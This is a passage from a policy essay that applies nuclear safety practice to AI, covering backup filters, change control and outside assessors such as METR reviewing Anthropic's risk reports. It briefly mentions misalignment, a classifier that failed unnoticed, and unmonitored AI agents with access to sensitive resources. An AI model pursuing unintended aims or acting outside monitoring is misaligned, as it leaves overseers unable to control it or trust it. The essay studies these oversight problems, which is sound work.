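Even good evidence leaves some chance that an inability claim is wrong. In the same example, suppose the company's automatic filters and account checks would stop nine out of ten determined people from getting dangerous help. If these safeguards are just as likely to work when the inability claim is wrong, the chance that a given determined person succeeds falls from at most 2.4% to 0.24%, or from 11% to 1.1%.

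A company that runs a language model on its own computers can add a filter, so it does not need the equivalent of a highest reliability claim. It should normally keep such a backup even if it is confident in how it filtered the training data. For a published model, the safety case would depend much more on the claim that the model is unable to do the harmful task, and under ONR's approach, the company would need correspondingly stronger evidence for that claim.

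The backup should be as different from the main safeguard as practical. If the company used the same list of key terms to filter the training data and to block dangerous answers, both safeguards could fail when a term is missing from the list. Account checks would not share this weakness, although a criminal might get around them with a stolen identity.

A backup also has to be working. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap involving one of its classifiers (automatic filters), and retroactively raised its risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that the report also covers an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted AI agents with access to sensitive resources. Nuclear operators regularly test standby equipment to find such hidden failures. If a company sent its filter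 a set of known dangerous requests every month, a complete failure would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, and for a month at most.

The practice assumes that the backup's drawbacks are reasonable. Filters block some legitimate questions, and account checks put off some legitimate users and intrude on their privacy. If a model almost certainly lacks the ability, a strict filter might do more harm than good, and a regulator could accept a lighter backup, such as reviewing suspicious conversations afterwards.

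### Reviewing the claim after a change

Licence Condition 22 requires nuclear operators to control any modification that might affect safety and classify it by its significance. An AI regulator could adopt this with little alteration. The company would list the assumptions behind its inability claim and check the list before each change. The table gives some examples.

| Change | Why the claim might fail | Possible check |
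|---|---|---|
| Further training on scientific papers | The papers may contain the missing knowledge | Filter the papers and repeat the tests |
| Access to a search engine | The model can look up what it never learned | Test the model and search engine together |
| More computing time per answer | The model may work out more for itself | Repeat the tests with the new limit |
| Publishing the weights | Anyone can retrain the model and leave out the other safeguards | Retrain a copy as a determined user would |

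Existing rules cover part of this. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a substantially modified model, and the EU code expects a company to update its report if a change materially undermines the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Following nuclear practice would add a classification agreed before the change. A company could then correct a spelling mistake in the interface immediately but would need an independent review before connecting the model to a laboratory robot.

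The practice assumes that the company knows which changes matter. That is harder to judge for AI than for a pond, because a small change in training can affect abilities that seem unrelated. So the company should repeat a short set of tests even after changes it considers minor.

Rapid progress in AI creates another difficulty, because ONR's periodic reviews are typically ten years apart. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the AI abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) favours periodic assessments of a whole company over a single check when a model is released. These assessments would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

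Periodic assessments can still be slow. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after the date it covered, and a developer could have trained or modified several models in that time. A regulator would need to require reviews when capabilities change, as well as on fixed dates.

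### Outside assessors and what they can see

A developer making an inability claim should also explain why the model lacks the ability. METR's review of another part of the August report illustrates this, although it concerned misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, and much less because of the safeguards or Anthropic's efforts to give the models good aims. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

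METR had relied on limited capability before, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). There it agreed that the risk was very low, and cited the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4 when discussing its main disagreement with Anthropic's argument.

A model that is not yet good enough to do something is different from one designed to be unable to do it. A developer that filters training data to keep an ability out can do the same for the next model. A model that is merely not good enough yet has no such protection, and its developer is usually trying to make the next one better. An AI version of ONR's ranking would not count this kind of weakness as a safeguard. A company could still use it to justify using a particular model for now, provided it said which improvement would make that justification invalid and what would replace it.

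METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact their review, though it made no redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) later announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. SecureBio and Accenture were also working with Anthropic as evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise and independence, which includes not holding Anthropic shares.

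Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR's team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. In the biological-weapons example, an assessor working inside the company would still need biologists and a test that another team could repeat.

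Better access for assessors does not necessarily give the public better evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. This may be a legitimate concern, and details about biological weapons would need even more protection. But the redactions conflict with Cotra's aim of letting outside scientists judge the evidence for themselves, and they slow the development of good practice because competitors cannot copy undisclosed methods.

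A regulator with legal powers could ease this conflict. It could see the confidential evidence, publish its reasoning and use what it learned from one company when questioning another. ONR's published assessments of the AP1000 show that a regulator can explain specific weaknesses in a commercial design in detail. An AI regulator would need specialists who understand the evidence, who would be hard to recruit while AI companies want the same people.

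The greatest difference is that ONR can withhold its consent until an operator supplies missing evidence, whereas METR cannot stop a company it disagrees with from using a model. METR's criticism can still have an effect. METR (2026) did not think the conclusion on automated research in Anthropic's February report was adequately supported, and it prepared an updated review to cover Anthropic's planned revisions.
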